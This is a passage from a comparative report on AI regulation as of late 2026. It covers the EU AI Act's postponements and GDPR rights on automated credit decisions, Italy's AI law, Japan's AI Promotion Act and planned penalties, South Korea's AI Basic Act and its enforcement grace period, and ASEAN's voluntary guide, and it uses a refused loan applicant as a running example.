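Shortly before the proposal, 127 civil society groups and trade unions warned that the wider package of digital reforms would be the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. In their joint opinion of 20 January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities accepted the aim of simplification, but worried about delaying protection in a fast-moving field and opposed several of the cuts. They had some success. The Commission had wanted to stop registering systems that providers exempt from the high-risk rules, but the final text keeps registration with a shorter form. The Commission had also wanted to loosen the conditions for using sensitive data to detect bias, but the legislators restored the stricter test, according to Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm.

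The argument about missing standards is fair, since it is hard to defend fining a software company for failing to meet a requirement that nobody has yet spelled out. But standards bodies, the Commission and national governments were responsible for the delay, and its consequences fall on applicants, job-seekers and others whom the systems assess.

Some of those people will go without the Act's high-risk protections well beyond 2027. The Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Postponing the start date by sixteen months also postponed this cut-off. A credit-scoring system launched in November 2027 can therefore remain in use without meeting the high-risk requirements until its design changes significantly. Because the exemption applies to the type and model, the recitals allow the supplier to keep selling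 copies after the deadline. The legislators call this a grace period, but only systems intended for public authorities have a final date for compliance, 2 August 2030. The exemption's effect on private lenders will depend on what counts as a significant change. Lenders update their scoring models regularly, and a supervisor could reasonably treat a rebuilt model as a new design but not one with a minor adjustment.

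The Omnibus also weakened a duty that already applied. Since February 2025, Article 4 had required providers and deployers to ensure, as best they could, a "sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff who work with AI. They must now take measures to "support the development" of literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. According to the recitals, the stricter duty did not suit every company and burdened small ones. The Commission had originally proposed only encouraging companies to act, so the final version is a compromise. A bank that does nothing is still in breach, but a short online course might now be enough. The law firm Lewis Silkin reads the duty as requiring records of training, not proof of competence. It adds that deployers of high-risk systems will still face the stricter rule in Article 26 on the competence of overseers, which applies from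 December 2027.

In December 2026 the position is as follows.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring and manipulative AI; the AI literacy duty, softened in July 2026 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose AI models; national rules on penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties to tell people they are dealing with an AI system and to disclose deepfakes; complaints to authorities; on paper, the right to an explanation; the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models |
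| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that produces sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material; machine-readable marking of output from older generative systems |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the eight listed areas, including Articles 14, 26 and 27 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

The Omnibus postponed three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, but not the right to an explanation in Article 86, which is in a different chapter and has formally applied since August 2026. Yet Article 86 covers only decisions based on "high-risk" systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. The exemption for existing systems may also exclude most systems now in use. A loan applicant could invoke Article 86 today, but her bank could reasonably argue that it does not yet owe her an explanation.

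### The loan applicant and the GDPR

If a bank used an AI system to score a loan applicant and refused her credit today, she could do very little under the AI Act. The bank does not yet have to tell her that a high-risk system scored her, assess the system's effect on people like her, or assign a competent person to oversee it. She might have a claim if the score penalised her for social behaviour unrelated to credit, since the ban on social scoring already applies and carries the Act's highest fines. The ban clearly would not cover an ordinary score based on income and debts.

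She has a much better claim under an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. The GDPR does not call itself human-centric, though one of its recitals says that data processing should "serve mankind". Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A bank that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let her obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

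For years, the word "solely" weakened the GDPR's restriction on decisions based solely on automated processing. A lender could argue that an employee had signed the refusal, even if the employee never departed from the score, and the credit agency that supplied the score could argue that it had decided nothing. The Court of Justice addressed the second argument on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. When OQ asked SCHUFA for an explanation, the agency described its method in general terms, withheld the rest as a trade secret, and maintained that the lender had made the decision.

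The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise applicants would be left without an explanation, because the lender that takes the decision cannot explain the score, and the agency that can explain it denies taking a decision. The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person objects.

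In the running example, the bank operates the scoring system itself. If the system rejects everyone below the cut-off, Article 22 applies directly and the applicant hardly needs the SCHUFA ruling. The ruling matters if the bank says a loan officer made the decision. Her lawyer would reply that the officer drew strongly on the score and that a formal signature should not defeat her right. That argument extends the ruling beyond its facts, because in SCHUFA one company sent the score to another. The extension seems sound, but Article 22 would not apply if the officer really weighed other evidence and sometimes overruled the score.

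A second ruling, of 27 February 2025, concerns what people can find out about automated decisions. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found the customer insufficiently creditworthy. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, which the court interpreted as an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. It may be enough to tell applicants how far different data would have changed the result, for instance that they would have passed the cut-off with one fewer open credit line, but handing over a formula is not enough. An agency that claims trade secrecy must show the material to the authority or court, which then weighs that secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

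For a solely automated refusal, the GDPR covers each of the applicant's original questions. The bank must disclose that it decides automatically, explain the logic and give her access to a person. If the bank does not comply, she can complain to the data protection authority, which can fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, or she can go to court and claim compensation. The AI Act gives her neither human review nor compensation, even once it applies in full. Its additions mostly apply before any dispute arises. The system must be designed and documented for oversight, and a supervisor can inspect it without waiting for a complaint. Article 86 of the Act also entitles her to an explanation when a person made the decision with the system's help, a case that Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover. Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR already provides the explanation.

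Consumer credit law now closes part of that gap. A 2023 directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, gives consumers a right to human intervention whenever a credit check involves automated processing of their data, even if the whole decision is not automated. Consumers can ask for an explanation and for a review of the assessment and the decision. Directives take effect through national law, so an applicant's exact rights depend on how her country has transposed this one. In substance, these rights are very close to what a drafter might write to make "respect autonomy" enforceable for bank loans.

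In November 2025 the Commission proposed, in a separate bill on data law, amending Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the same decision. That would make automated lending easier to justify, although the applicant would keep the right to human intervention.

### Enforcement so far

Data protection authorities have already enforced credit applicants' rights against companies. In May 2023 Berlin's data protection commissioner fined a bank €300,000. The bank's system had rejected a customer's online credit card application despite the customer's high income and good credit rating. When the customer asked why, the bank gave only general information about its scoring procedure. In 2025 Hamburg's commissioner fined a financial company €492,000 after it automatically rejected credit card applications and failed to give customers adequate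 reasons.

The sums are small by a bank's standards, but each case passes the seven questions in practice as well as on paper, because a named company had a specific duty already in force, an authority investigated, and the company paid. The Berlin case began because one customer found the refusal implausible and complained, whereas a customer with a mediocre income might have assumed the automated decision was correct.

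The AI Act cannot produce a comparable case on oversight of credit scoring before December 2027, because no bank can breach Article 26 until then. Authorities have been able to fine companies for prohibited practices since August 2025, provided their governments have appointed them and passed the necessary penalty rules. Those bans cover extreme uses that most banks, employers and schools using AI have no reason to attempt. The AI Office gained wider powers in 2026, including inspections and daily penalty payments. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, explains that the Office will supervise AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, with exceptions for certain fields left to national authorities.

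### Italy's "anthropocentric" law

The AI Act applies directly in every member state, which leaves limited room for national AI statutes. Italy passed the first comprehensive one, Law 132 of 2025, in force since 10 October 2025. Its opening article promotes the correct, transparent and responsible use of AI "in an anthropocentric dimension", and its general principles include respect for human autonomy and decision-making. Like Article 1 of the AI Act, these passages don't require companies to do anything specific. The law also states that it creates no new obligations for AI systems and general-purpose models beyond those in the AI Act.

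Several of its provisions nonetheless bind people and institutions that use AI. Only judges may interpret the law, assess evidence and decide cases. Doctors keep the final decision on treatment, and patients have a right to know when AI is involved. Lawyers, accountants and other professionals may use AI only to support their own work and must tell clients about it in plain language, though the article sets no penalty of its own. Employers must inform workers when they use AI. Children under 14 need a parent's consent to use AI services. The harshest provision makes it a crime, punishable by one to five years in prison, to harm a person by spreading a deceptive AI-made image, video or recording of them without their consent.

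The law also appoints Italy's authorities under the AI Act. The national cybersecurity agency is in charge of market surveillance, and the Bank of Italy keeps its oversight of lenders. These appointments may be the most useful part of the law for Italian loan applicants, because they settle who will inspect banks' scoring systems once the EU's duties apply.

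## Japan: a human-centric doctrine and a law without penalties

A Japanese government council adopted the Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* on 29 March 2019, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Comparison of AI guidelines*. The EU's expert group presented its guidelines ten days later, and the EU went on to turn parts of them into duties backed by fines. Japan's parliament, the Diet, passed an AI statute in 2025 that contains no penalties and never uses the phrase "human-centric".

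### The Social Principles and Society 5.0

The doctrine starts from the society Japan wants, which the government calls "Society 5.0". In this stage after the information society, AI, robotics and connected devices would help people of all kinds pursue their own well-being. The council hoped AI would ease the problems caused by Japan's labour shortage, ageing population and rural depopulation. To reach Society 5.0, Japan would have to become an "AI-Ready Society", in which people do much of the adapting by redesigning schools, companies and public institutions to make full use of the technology.

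The council set limits on this through three values: dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. Under dignity, it warned against a society that depends too heavily on AI or uses it to control behaviour for the sake of efficiency. It then set out seven principles covering human-centricity, education, privacy, security, fair competition, fairness with accountability and transparency, and innovation.

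Under the human-centric principle, AI must not infringe the fundamental rights guaranteed by Japan's constitution and international standards, and people "must judge and decide for themselves how to use" it. The second requirement protects whoever uses the AI, which in the case of the refused loan is the bank. The applicant would benefit more from the fairness principle, which calls for "appropriate explanations" of when AI is in use and where its data come from, but only case by case.

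The council addressed these principles to society at large, especially lawmakers and officials. It left developers and businesses to write their own more detailed rules. Under the seventh principle, the government should reform regulations that hold AI back. The light statute of 2025 was therefore consistent with at least one part of the doctrine.

Japan held the G20 presidency in 2019, and the council had urged it to "take a leadership role in international discussions". The principles that the G20 (2019) supported on 9 June took their wording from the OECD, so Japan probably exerted its influence by putting the subject on the agenda. Japan had already introduced principles for AI development when it hosted a G7 ministers' meeting in April 2016, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

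### The AI Promotion Act, article by article

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Japan's AI Promotion Act* notes that in early 2024 the government signalled a preference for strong regulation. The bill that the Diet passed on 28 May 2025 took a different approach. The law came fully into effect on 1 September 2025, and Japanese Law Translation provides an English text, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* (2025).

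Article 3 sets out the basic principles, under which Japan is to keep its ability to develop AI and make its AI industry more competitive. The fourth paragraph states that improper use of AI may facilitate crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement, so transparency and other necessary measures "must be implemented", but it doesn't specify who must implement them. The article doesn't mention human dignity or human oversight.

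Article 7 matters most to companies. It covers any business that develops or supplies products using AI, or uses AI in its own work, so it applies to both the bank and its software supplier. These businesses are to "endeavor" to become more efficient and create new industries by actively using AI, which is the most concrete step the article encourages. They also "must cooperate" with national and local government measures. This duty is stronger than the one in Article 6 for universities, which need only endeavor to cooperate. But its content depends on the measures the government adopts, and the law sets no penalty for a business that refuses.

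Article 13 requires the government to issue guidelines that follow "the purport of the international norms". Principles like the OECD's can therefore enter Japanese policy under a statute without binding any company.

Article 16 is the closest the Act comes to enforcement. The government is to gather information on AI, analyse cases where improper use has infringed people's rights, and consider countermeasures. It can then give companies guidance, advice and information, "or take other necessary measures". The article does not give the government power to demand documents, enter premises or order a company to change a system.

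It also does not mention publishing the names of companies, although publicity is the obvious substitute for a fine. Officials who wanted to name a company would have to rely on the words "other necessary measures" or on the power to provide information to "other people". A company could reasonably object that this wording is too vague to authorise the state to damage its reputation.

Most of the remaining articles organise the government. The prime minister chairs an AI headquarters that includes every minister, and the cabinet must adopt a basic plan. Chambers' legal guide *AI Regulation in Japan* notes that many of the provisions are directed at national and local authorities. A supplementary article requires the government to review the Act in light of international trends and social and economic change, which it soon did.

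### What the plan and guidelines require

The basic plan assigns work to ministries and affects companies mainly through funding. According to the OECD's policy database, its principles include promoting innovation while mitigating risks, and adjusting policy quickly as circumstances change. On 19 December 2025, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told her AI minister to start work under the first plan at once and to add investment targets, regulatory reform and a data strategy by the following summer. Her instruction appears in the Cabinet Office's *人工知能基本計画の改定に向けて* (2026), a discussion paper on revising the plan.

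The headquarters settled the draft of a second plan on 10 July 2026. In remarks published by the Prime Minister's Office (*人工知能戦略本部*, 2026), Takaichi promised concentrated public and private investment in robotics, labour-saving systems, defence and cybersecurity. She also announced a review of the AI Promotion Act and a stronger AI Safety Institute, the public body that evaluates AI models, so that the government could assess powerful systems itself.

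The guidelines foreseen in Article 13 also exist, and their title translates roughly as guidelines on ensuring the appropriateness of AI research, development and use. They state expectations, but the Act gives officials no means of enforcing them. In *人工知能基本計画（素案）に関する意見* (2026), the Japan Association of New Economy complained that the government had allowed less than a week for comments on the second plan, and noted that the association had objected to a similar process for the guidelines.

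Further guidelines on intellectual property, from August 2026, urge companies that offer generative AI to disclose how they collect training data. The Japan Times' *Government urges AI firms to disclose learning data* (2026) reports that they extend to foreign companies serving Japan. The guidelines are not binding, and Amber V (2026), in *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data*, found the Japanese public sceptical for that reason.

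### The case for guidance, and the companies that refused to answer

The government starts its case for this approach by noting that Japan lags in developing and using AI and that many of its citizens are anxious about the technology. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025) presents the Act as an addition to criminal law and the laws on particular industries, with the aim of making Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI. On this view, existing laws already cover fraud committed with AI and banks that use AI, so a general AI law with heavy penalties would duplicate those rules and discourage companies that Japan wants to attract.

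Guidance can also work well without the threat of a fine. A company that needs licences, public contracts or a ministry's goodwill has reason to follow official advice, and one with a well-known brand has reason to avoid a public rebuke. Guidance is weakest against companies with few such ties to Japan, and several leading AI developers are foreign.

The objection is that Article 16 lets a company decide whether to answer when officials ask how a model works, because they cannot compel a reply. If the company does not answer, officials would have little to publish except the refusal, which would weaken the threat of publicity as well as the investigation.

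On 18 November 2026 a Cabinet Office working group reviewing the Act circulated an outline stating that the government had carried out investigations under Article 16 and that some businesses had not cooperated. The news site 日本時事新聞, in *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026), points out that the outline does not identify the companies or the investigations. This weakens the argument from reputation, because a company loses no standing with its customers when its refusal is reported anonymously.

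The episode doesn't prove that guidance generally fails. The outline refers to "some" businesses, which suggests that others answered, and it is hard to judge how serious the refusals were without knowing what the officials asked. The group's members had mixed views at their first meeting on 28 October. One opinion in the minutes was that voluntary information-gathering works in some areas but not others, and that it may be time to require certain disclosures by law. Another was that Article 16 presupposes an infringement that has already occurred, so it is unclear whether officials can ask for a report when they only fear one. These comments come from 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026).

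Members also found a gap in the argument from existing law, because industry laws regulate the use of AI in fields such as lending or medicine but not the development and testing of the underlying models. Civil liability is also unsettled. *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability* (2026) reports that current law does not make clear whether the user, the service provider or the developer is responsible when an AI agent buys the wrong thing. An expert panel began work on that question on 24 November and hopes to report as early as June 2027.

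### Penalties for the most dangerous systems only

The government has accepted part of the objection. On 27 November 2026 its AI strategy panel outlined a bill to strengthen the state's authority and introduce penalties, which it wants to submit to the Diet after finalising the text, according to *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026).

The working group had already classified AI systems by capability and by the kind of risk they pose. Binding rules would apply only to highly capable systems that pose specific risks: cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and unexpected behaviour that causes serious disruption. Existing laws and guidelines would continue to cover everything else. The group considered it inappropriate to regulate all AI risks through one general law.

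Under the November outline, providers of these systems would have to take safety measures, report serious harm and answer the government's requests for information. Officials could recommend changes and, if necessary, order them. A provider could be punished for withholding a report or defying the government's instructions, but not for neglecting safety itself. The rules would also cover foreign services with a certain level of use in Japan, because members feared that the burden would otherwise fall on domestic companies alone.

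The outline of 18 November did not set the amounts. Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, reports proposed maximums of a ¥100 million fine (about $628,000) and a year in prison for individuals, and says officials could inspect premises. A fine of that size would hardly affect the largest AI companies. The power to inspect and the risk of prosecution would probably matter more.

Among the companies the group consulted, Anthropic's Japanese arm called voluntary efforts insufficient and supported binding rules limited to developers of the most advanced models. Google asked the government not to impose duties that apply before a system's release.

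Put to the seven questions, the three texts compare as follows.

| Question | Social Principles, 2019 | AI Promotion Act, 2025 | Amendment outlined in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force? | None | A statute in force | None unless the Diet passes it |
| Who is addressed? | Society, especially lawmakers and officials | Mainly the government; businesses through Article 7 | Providers of highly capable AI services, including foreign ones |
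| A specific act? | No | Only cooperation with government measures | Safety measures, reports of serious harm, answers to official requests |
| Does it apply yet? | As an expectation, since March 2019 | Yes, in full since September 2025 | No |
| Who verifies? | Nobody | The government, if companies cooperate | The government, from compulsory reports |
| Which authority can act? | None | The government can advise but not give orders | The government could give orders |
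| Penalty or remedy? | None | None | Penalties for defying the government; no remedy for individuals |

### The loan applicant in Japan

The AI Promotion Act does not entitle the applicant to know that a machine scored her, to learn why the bank refused her, or to have a person reconsider the decision. If she suspects that the system gives lower scores to people from her part of town, she can alert officials, who may study the case under Article 16 and advise the bank, but the Act does not let them order it to do anything. The proposed amendment would not help her either, because a credit-scoring system is not the kind of highly capable AI it covers.

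Existing law gives her a little more. Japan's data protection law lets her request the personal data the bank holds on her, with some exceptions, and have errors corrected. It has no counterpart to the right to human intervention in Article 22 of the GDPR. The Financial Services Agency, which supervises banks, can inspect her bank and order it to improve its operations, so the bank is likely to take official advice about its scoring system more seriously than a foreign AI developer would. The government's argument for guidance is most convincing here. But the agency will not decide whether she should have had the loan.

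## South Korea: binding duties with small fines and a grace period

South Korea also began with voluntary principles. In December 2020, its Ministry of Science and ICT issued national AI ethics guidelines that aimed at "human-centred AI". The three principles were respect for human dignity, the common good of society, and the use of technology for its proper purpose. Ten requirements covered human rights, privacy, diversity, the avoidance of harm, public benefit, solidarity, data management, accountability, safety and transparency. Developers and companies faced no penalty for ignoring the guidelines.

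Unlike Japan's Diet, South Korea's National Assembly then passed a statute with fines. Sangchul Park, a law professor who had advised the ministry against copying the EU, describes the process in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026). The ministry wanted the bill to declare that AI would be allowed first and regulated later. Civil society groups and the National Human Rights Commission objected, and the bill lapsed. Legislators dropped the clause from the next version, merged nineteen bills into one and passed it on 26 December 2024. The chair of the judiciary committee had urged colleagues to pass it first and fix any gaps later by amendment.

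The AI Basic Act, also translated as the AI Framework Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. Its first article promises "to protect human rights and dignity" while making the country more competitive, in the translation by the Georgetown research centre CSET, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). Like Article 1 of the EU's Act, that sentence imposes no duty a company could breach. Article 27 lets the government issue AI ethics principles, so the non-binding approach of 2020 continues under the statute. Of the ten requirements set out in 2020, safety, transparency and accountability became duties for companies, but solidarity and the common good did not. Article 34 also requires human oversight, which was not among the ten.

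### What counts as high-impact, and what follows

That duty applies only to high-impact AI, which covers systems that operate in a listed area and could significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights. The listed areas include drinking water, nuclear plants, the assessment of schoolchildren, and "employment and loan assessments".

Besides being on the list, a system must be capable of a significant effect. Under the draft decree of September 2025, the ministry would weigh the area of use, the severity and frequency of risks to basic rights, and the features of the field, according to the law firm Lee & Ko's summary in Chambers and Partners' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*. The company makes the first judgement before launch and can ask the ministry to confirm it. The Asia Business Daily reported that a later draft gave the ministry 30 days to answer.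 The law firm Baker Botts notes that the ministry's draft guidelines on classification are non-binding and that courts would make the final decision.

Few systems met the definition at first. Ministry officials reportedly named only self-driving vehicles of level 4 or above, which need no human driver under set conditions, as clear examples already on the market. This is a narrow reading, since the list also mentions loans. A bank could defend it much as SCHUFA defended itself, by arguing that a credit score is not itself a lending decision.

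A company that offers a high-impact system must take five kinds of measures, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. It must run a risk management plan. It must have a plan for explaining results, including the main criteria and an overview of the training data, as far as technically possible. It must also protect users, ensure that people oversee the system, and keep documents proving that it has taken these measures. The September draft also required companies to publish the main points on their websites, along with the name and contact details of the system's supervisor. A named person would then be answerable for a credit-scoring system, for example, but would not have to review individual applications.

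Article 35, by contrast, only requires companies to "endeavor" to assess a system's impact on basic rights. To encourage these assessments, the law requires public bodies buying high-impact AI to give priority to products that have undergone one. That may persuade a company that sells to ministries or public hospitals, but it gives a company that sells credit-scoring software to private banks very little reason to do an assessment.

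### Which breaches lead to a fine

The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $21,000, but it does not apply to most of the Act's duties. Article 43 lists three breaches that can be fined, and failing to have a human overseer is not one of them.

| Breach | Can the ministry fine the company directly? |
|---|---|
| Failing to tell users in advance that a product uses high-impact or generative AI | Yes |
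| Failing to appoint a local representative, for large foreign companies | Yes |
| Disobeying an order to correct a breach or suspend a service | Yes |
| No risk plan, explanation plan, user protection, human oversight or records for high-impact AI | No, only for disobeying a later order |
| No label on AI-generated output, including deepfakes | No, only for disobeying a later order |
| No safety measures for the very largest AI models | No, only for disobeying a later order |
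| No impact assessment | No; the duty is only to make efforts |

The law firm Cooley lists refusing an inspection among the breaches that can lead to a fine, but Lee & Ko and the Future of Privacy Forum do not.

Suppose the software company has put nobody in charge of its credit-scoring system. The ministry can demand records and inspect the premises under Article 40 only after it suspects a breach. If it confirms the breach, it can order the company to appoint someone. If the company complies, it pays no fine, however long the system ran unsupervised. If it refuses, it risks the same 30 million won fine as a company that fails to display a notice.

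So the ministry can punish a company for lacking an overseer only if the company disobeys an order. Much depends on what the ministry orders. Obeying an order to suspend a profitable service would cost a company far more than the fine. A large company could easily afford to defy the ministry, at least once, though few companies would want to be seen doing so in their home market.

### The grace period

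For now the Ministry of Science and ICT is not using most of these powers. In November 2025, its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* announced a grace period of at least a year on fines. By the time the Act took effect, the pause also covered investigations. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* called it a "de facto deferral of regulation" and listed the exceptions as deaths, human rights violations and damage to the nation. The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* similarly describes the exceptions as cases of serious social harm.

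Pausing investigations matters more than pausing fines, because without an investigation there is normally no order to violate. The exception for human rights violations might cover a scoring system that gives lower ratings to applicants from one part of town, since discrimination infringes a basic right. But the ministry decides which violations are serious enough, and it would have to learn about the pattern from someone else.

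South Korea's duties already bind companies, whereas the EU postponed its duties because companies were unprepared. A company with an unsupervised high-impact system in South Korea is therefore breaking the law now, even if no official will act. An injured person might use that breach in a claim for damages, but it is unclear how much weight a judge would give it.

The grace period lasts until at least 22 January 2027, so as of December 2026 the ministry has not yet needed to extend it. The ministry created the grace period by announcement and could presumably extend it the same way, without asking the National Assembly.

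The Assembly has amended the Act, mostly to promote the industry. The text as amended on 20 January 2026 (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026) includes new articles on subsidising the cost of using AI and on supporting research institutes. Since 21 July, public bodies have had to consider AI products first when they buy, and the state has had to support people who struggle to use AI, according to *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026) in the newspaper Edaily. Changes to the regulatory articles may follow. In an action plan finalised in February 2026, a presidential council instructs the ministry to prepare them, and Park helped to draft the proposal behind that instruction.

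### "All roar, no bite"

The best-known criticism came before the Act was in force. In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, Kyoungsic Min, a privacy counsel, concluded from the September 2025 draft decree that the government had made the law's regulatory side "largely symbolic". Min argues that the ministry delayed the consequences through the grace period and narrowed the law's reach wherever it could. The ministry declined to add any new area to the high-impact list and set the threshold for the largest models at 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the EU's figure. It also excused companies that use AI from taking separate measures if the developer had already met its obligations.

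The ministry does not really dispute the direction, and on the day the Act took effect it said that it was following a principle of "minimum necessary regulation", in a press release that Park quotes. It argues that the field is young, the terms are unfamiliar and companies need time to find out whether the Act covers them. It held more than 70 rounds of consultation on the decree, opened a help desk, and offered companies advice and money for impact assessments. Some critics think even this is too heavy. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from a Washington think tank that favours light regulation, objects to broad definitions and "blunt regulatory triggers", and Edaily found companies still worried in July 2026 about how to tell whether a system is high-impact.

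Foreign companies seem content with the Act. *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business described the country's first year, with its emphasis on guidance over punishment, as a reference for other governments. Approval from a company in the regulated industry is fair evidence that the rules are not driving investment away, but it does not show that they protect anyone.

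Min's title overstates the case a little. The duty to provide human oversight has legal force, falls on a named kind of company, requires a specific measure and has applied since January 2026. A ministry can verify compliance, demand records and give orders, none of which Japan's law allows. The duty passes six of the seven questions if the paused investigations count as a check. It is weak on the last because the fine is small and indirect and the injured person receives nothing. The grace period has also so far been shorter than the "multi-year" one Min predicted.

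Min is right about the current state of enforcement, though, and the ministry's defence does not fully answer the criticism. The ministry could reasonably have spared companies fines while they learned and still carried out inspections to find out how many had appointed an overseer and whether the overseers did anything.

### Whom the duties protect

Park's objection would apply whatever the size of the fine. Most of the Act's duties protect "users" of AI, but the woman who applied for a loan is an "affected person" rather than a user, because she is affected by another party's system.

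According to Park, the ministry's rules made this worse. The statute places its duties on "AI business operators", a category that includes both companies that develop AI and companies that offer services built on it. The ministry interpreted this category to exclude deployers and counted them among the users in need of protection. In the loan example, the software company owes its duties to the bank, which counts as the user, and not to the applicant. The advance notice required by Article 31 therefore goes to the bank, which presumably already knew that the system it bought contains AI.

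The other articles hardly help her. The user protection measures protect the bank. Under Article 3, affected people should be able to obtain a clear and meaningful explanation, but this is a general principle that does not specify who must provide one. Park finds that the impact assessment is the only regulatory duty meant for affected people, and it is the one that companies need only make efforts to carry out.

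Park has campaigned for rules tailored to each industry and so is not neutral. The ministry's reading also has some merit, because a small lender may know very little about the software it buys and the developer is better placed to test it. But a large bank can demand information from its supplier by contract, without a statute, whereas the applicant has no contract with the supplier and could not negotiate one.

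### Is the real power in data protection law?

Min concludes that the Personal Information Protection Act is the only law with enough enforcement power for the job, and the fines support this. Chung, Han and colleagues report in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* that the data protection authority fined two online platforms a total of about 100 billion won in 2022 for using personal information for targeted advertising without valid consent. That total is more than 3,000 times the maximum fine under the AI Basic Act. The authority can also act quickly. In February 2025, eleven months before the AI Basic Act took effect, it announced a suspension of new downloads of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek over possible breaches of the Personal Information Protection Act.

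The law also gives the loan applicant rights. Article 37-2, in force since March 2024, covers fully automated decisions about a person. The legal scholar Yang Seung-yeop (2025) considers it the country's main guarantee of a right to know about AI and have a say in its use. If the bank's system refuses her without human involvement, she can ask for an explanation. In some cases she can also reject the decision and have a person decide instead. She cannot do so if she consented to automated processing or if the bank needed it for a contract, and lenders will often be able to claim that need. An older statute on credit information goes further, letting borrowers ask whether the lender used an automated evaluation and on what main criteria, submit information in their favour, and request a new calculation.

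Min's claim is still too strong. The 2022 penalties concerned consent to advertising, so they do not show that the authority would fine a bank as heavily for failing to explain a refusal. Companies could use the word "fully" in Article 37-2 for the same defence that "solely" allowed in the GDPR. Data protection law also does little about dangers that do not come from personal data, such as those from an AI system that controls a water plant. And the authority may have trouble making companies cooperate. The Korea Herald's *Penalties for obstructing personal data breach probes, stronger sanctions for collusion* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a member of the ruling party had a bill pending to punish those who obstruct the authority's investigations into data breaches.

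However, Min is broadly right about the applicant's position. The applicant's claims to an explanation and a review come from the laws on personal data and credit information, which the AI Basic Act's grace period does not suspend.

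## The ASEAN guide on AI governance: a shared principle that binds no member

The eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) share a guide on AI governance that contains no duties. South Korea, by contrast, does have AI duties, though its ministry has mostly chosen not to enforce them yet.

ASEAN promotes cooperation among governments as different as those of Singapore, Vietnam and Myanmar. Its charter requires members to decide by consultation and consensus, so one member can normally block a decision. If they cannot agree, or if one of them seriously breaches the charter, the matter goes to a summit of leaders, who also seek consensus. Unlike the European Commission, ASEAN's secretariat cannot take a member to court. ASEAN also has no equivalent of an EU regulation, which binds companies directly.

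ASEAN members can bind one another by treaty. Under an ASEAN (2019) protocol, panels and an appeal body hear disputes about listed economic agreements. Policy guidance is not an agreement, so panels cannot rule against a member for ignoring it. Even a signed treaty may not take effect. A database at the National University of Singapore still lists the e-ASEAN Agreement (2000) as not in force.

### What ASEAN means by "human-centricity"

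In February 2024 ASEAN endorsed its *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*. It is for organisations whose commercial work involves building or using "traditional" AI, meaning systems that predict, classify or recommend. This includes credit scoring, and the guide mentions predicting consumers' creditworthiness as an example.

Human-centricity is one of the guide's seven principles. The others are transparency and explainability, fairness and equity, security and safety, privacy and data governance, accountability and integrity, and robustness and reliability. Under the human-centric principle, AI systems should respect "human-centred values" and pursue benefits for society, including people's "well-being, nutrition, happiness, etc." Companies should not exploit vulnerable people or use "dark patterns", designs that trick users into choices they would not otherwise make. They should also consider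 how a system will affect jobs and study how users experience it, for instance by trying it out on a small, varied group of staff.

This version of the principle draws more on product design and welfare than on law. It does not mention human rights, which is what "human-centric" usually means in European papers, and the guide covers human control under its accountability principle instead. The bank could follow it fairly well by giving applicants an honest, easy-to-use online form.

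The guide is better for the applicant than South Korea's statute in one respect. It defines a "user" as a person or entity that interacts with an AI system or service and can be affected by its decisions. A woman who applies through the bank's website fits that definition, whereas under South Korea's statute the user is the bank.

Most of the guide's sentences use "should", but a few use "must". Developers and deployers "must reasonably avoid" letting characteristics such as gender and ethnicity drive decisions. In a statute, that would seriously constrain a lender. Here it has no legal force, because the conclusion recommends that member states, developers and deployers apply the guide "on voluntary basis" and specifies that nothing in the guide changes anyone's legal rights or obligations.

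### The practices it recommends

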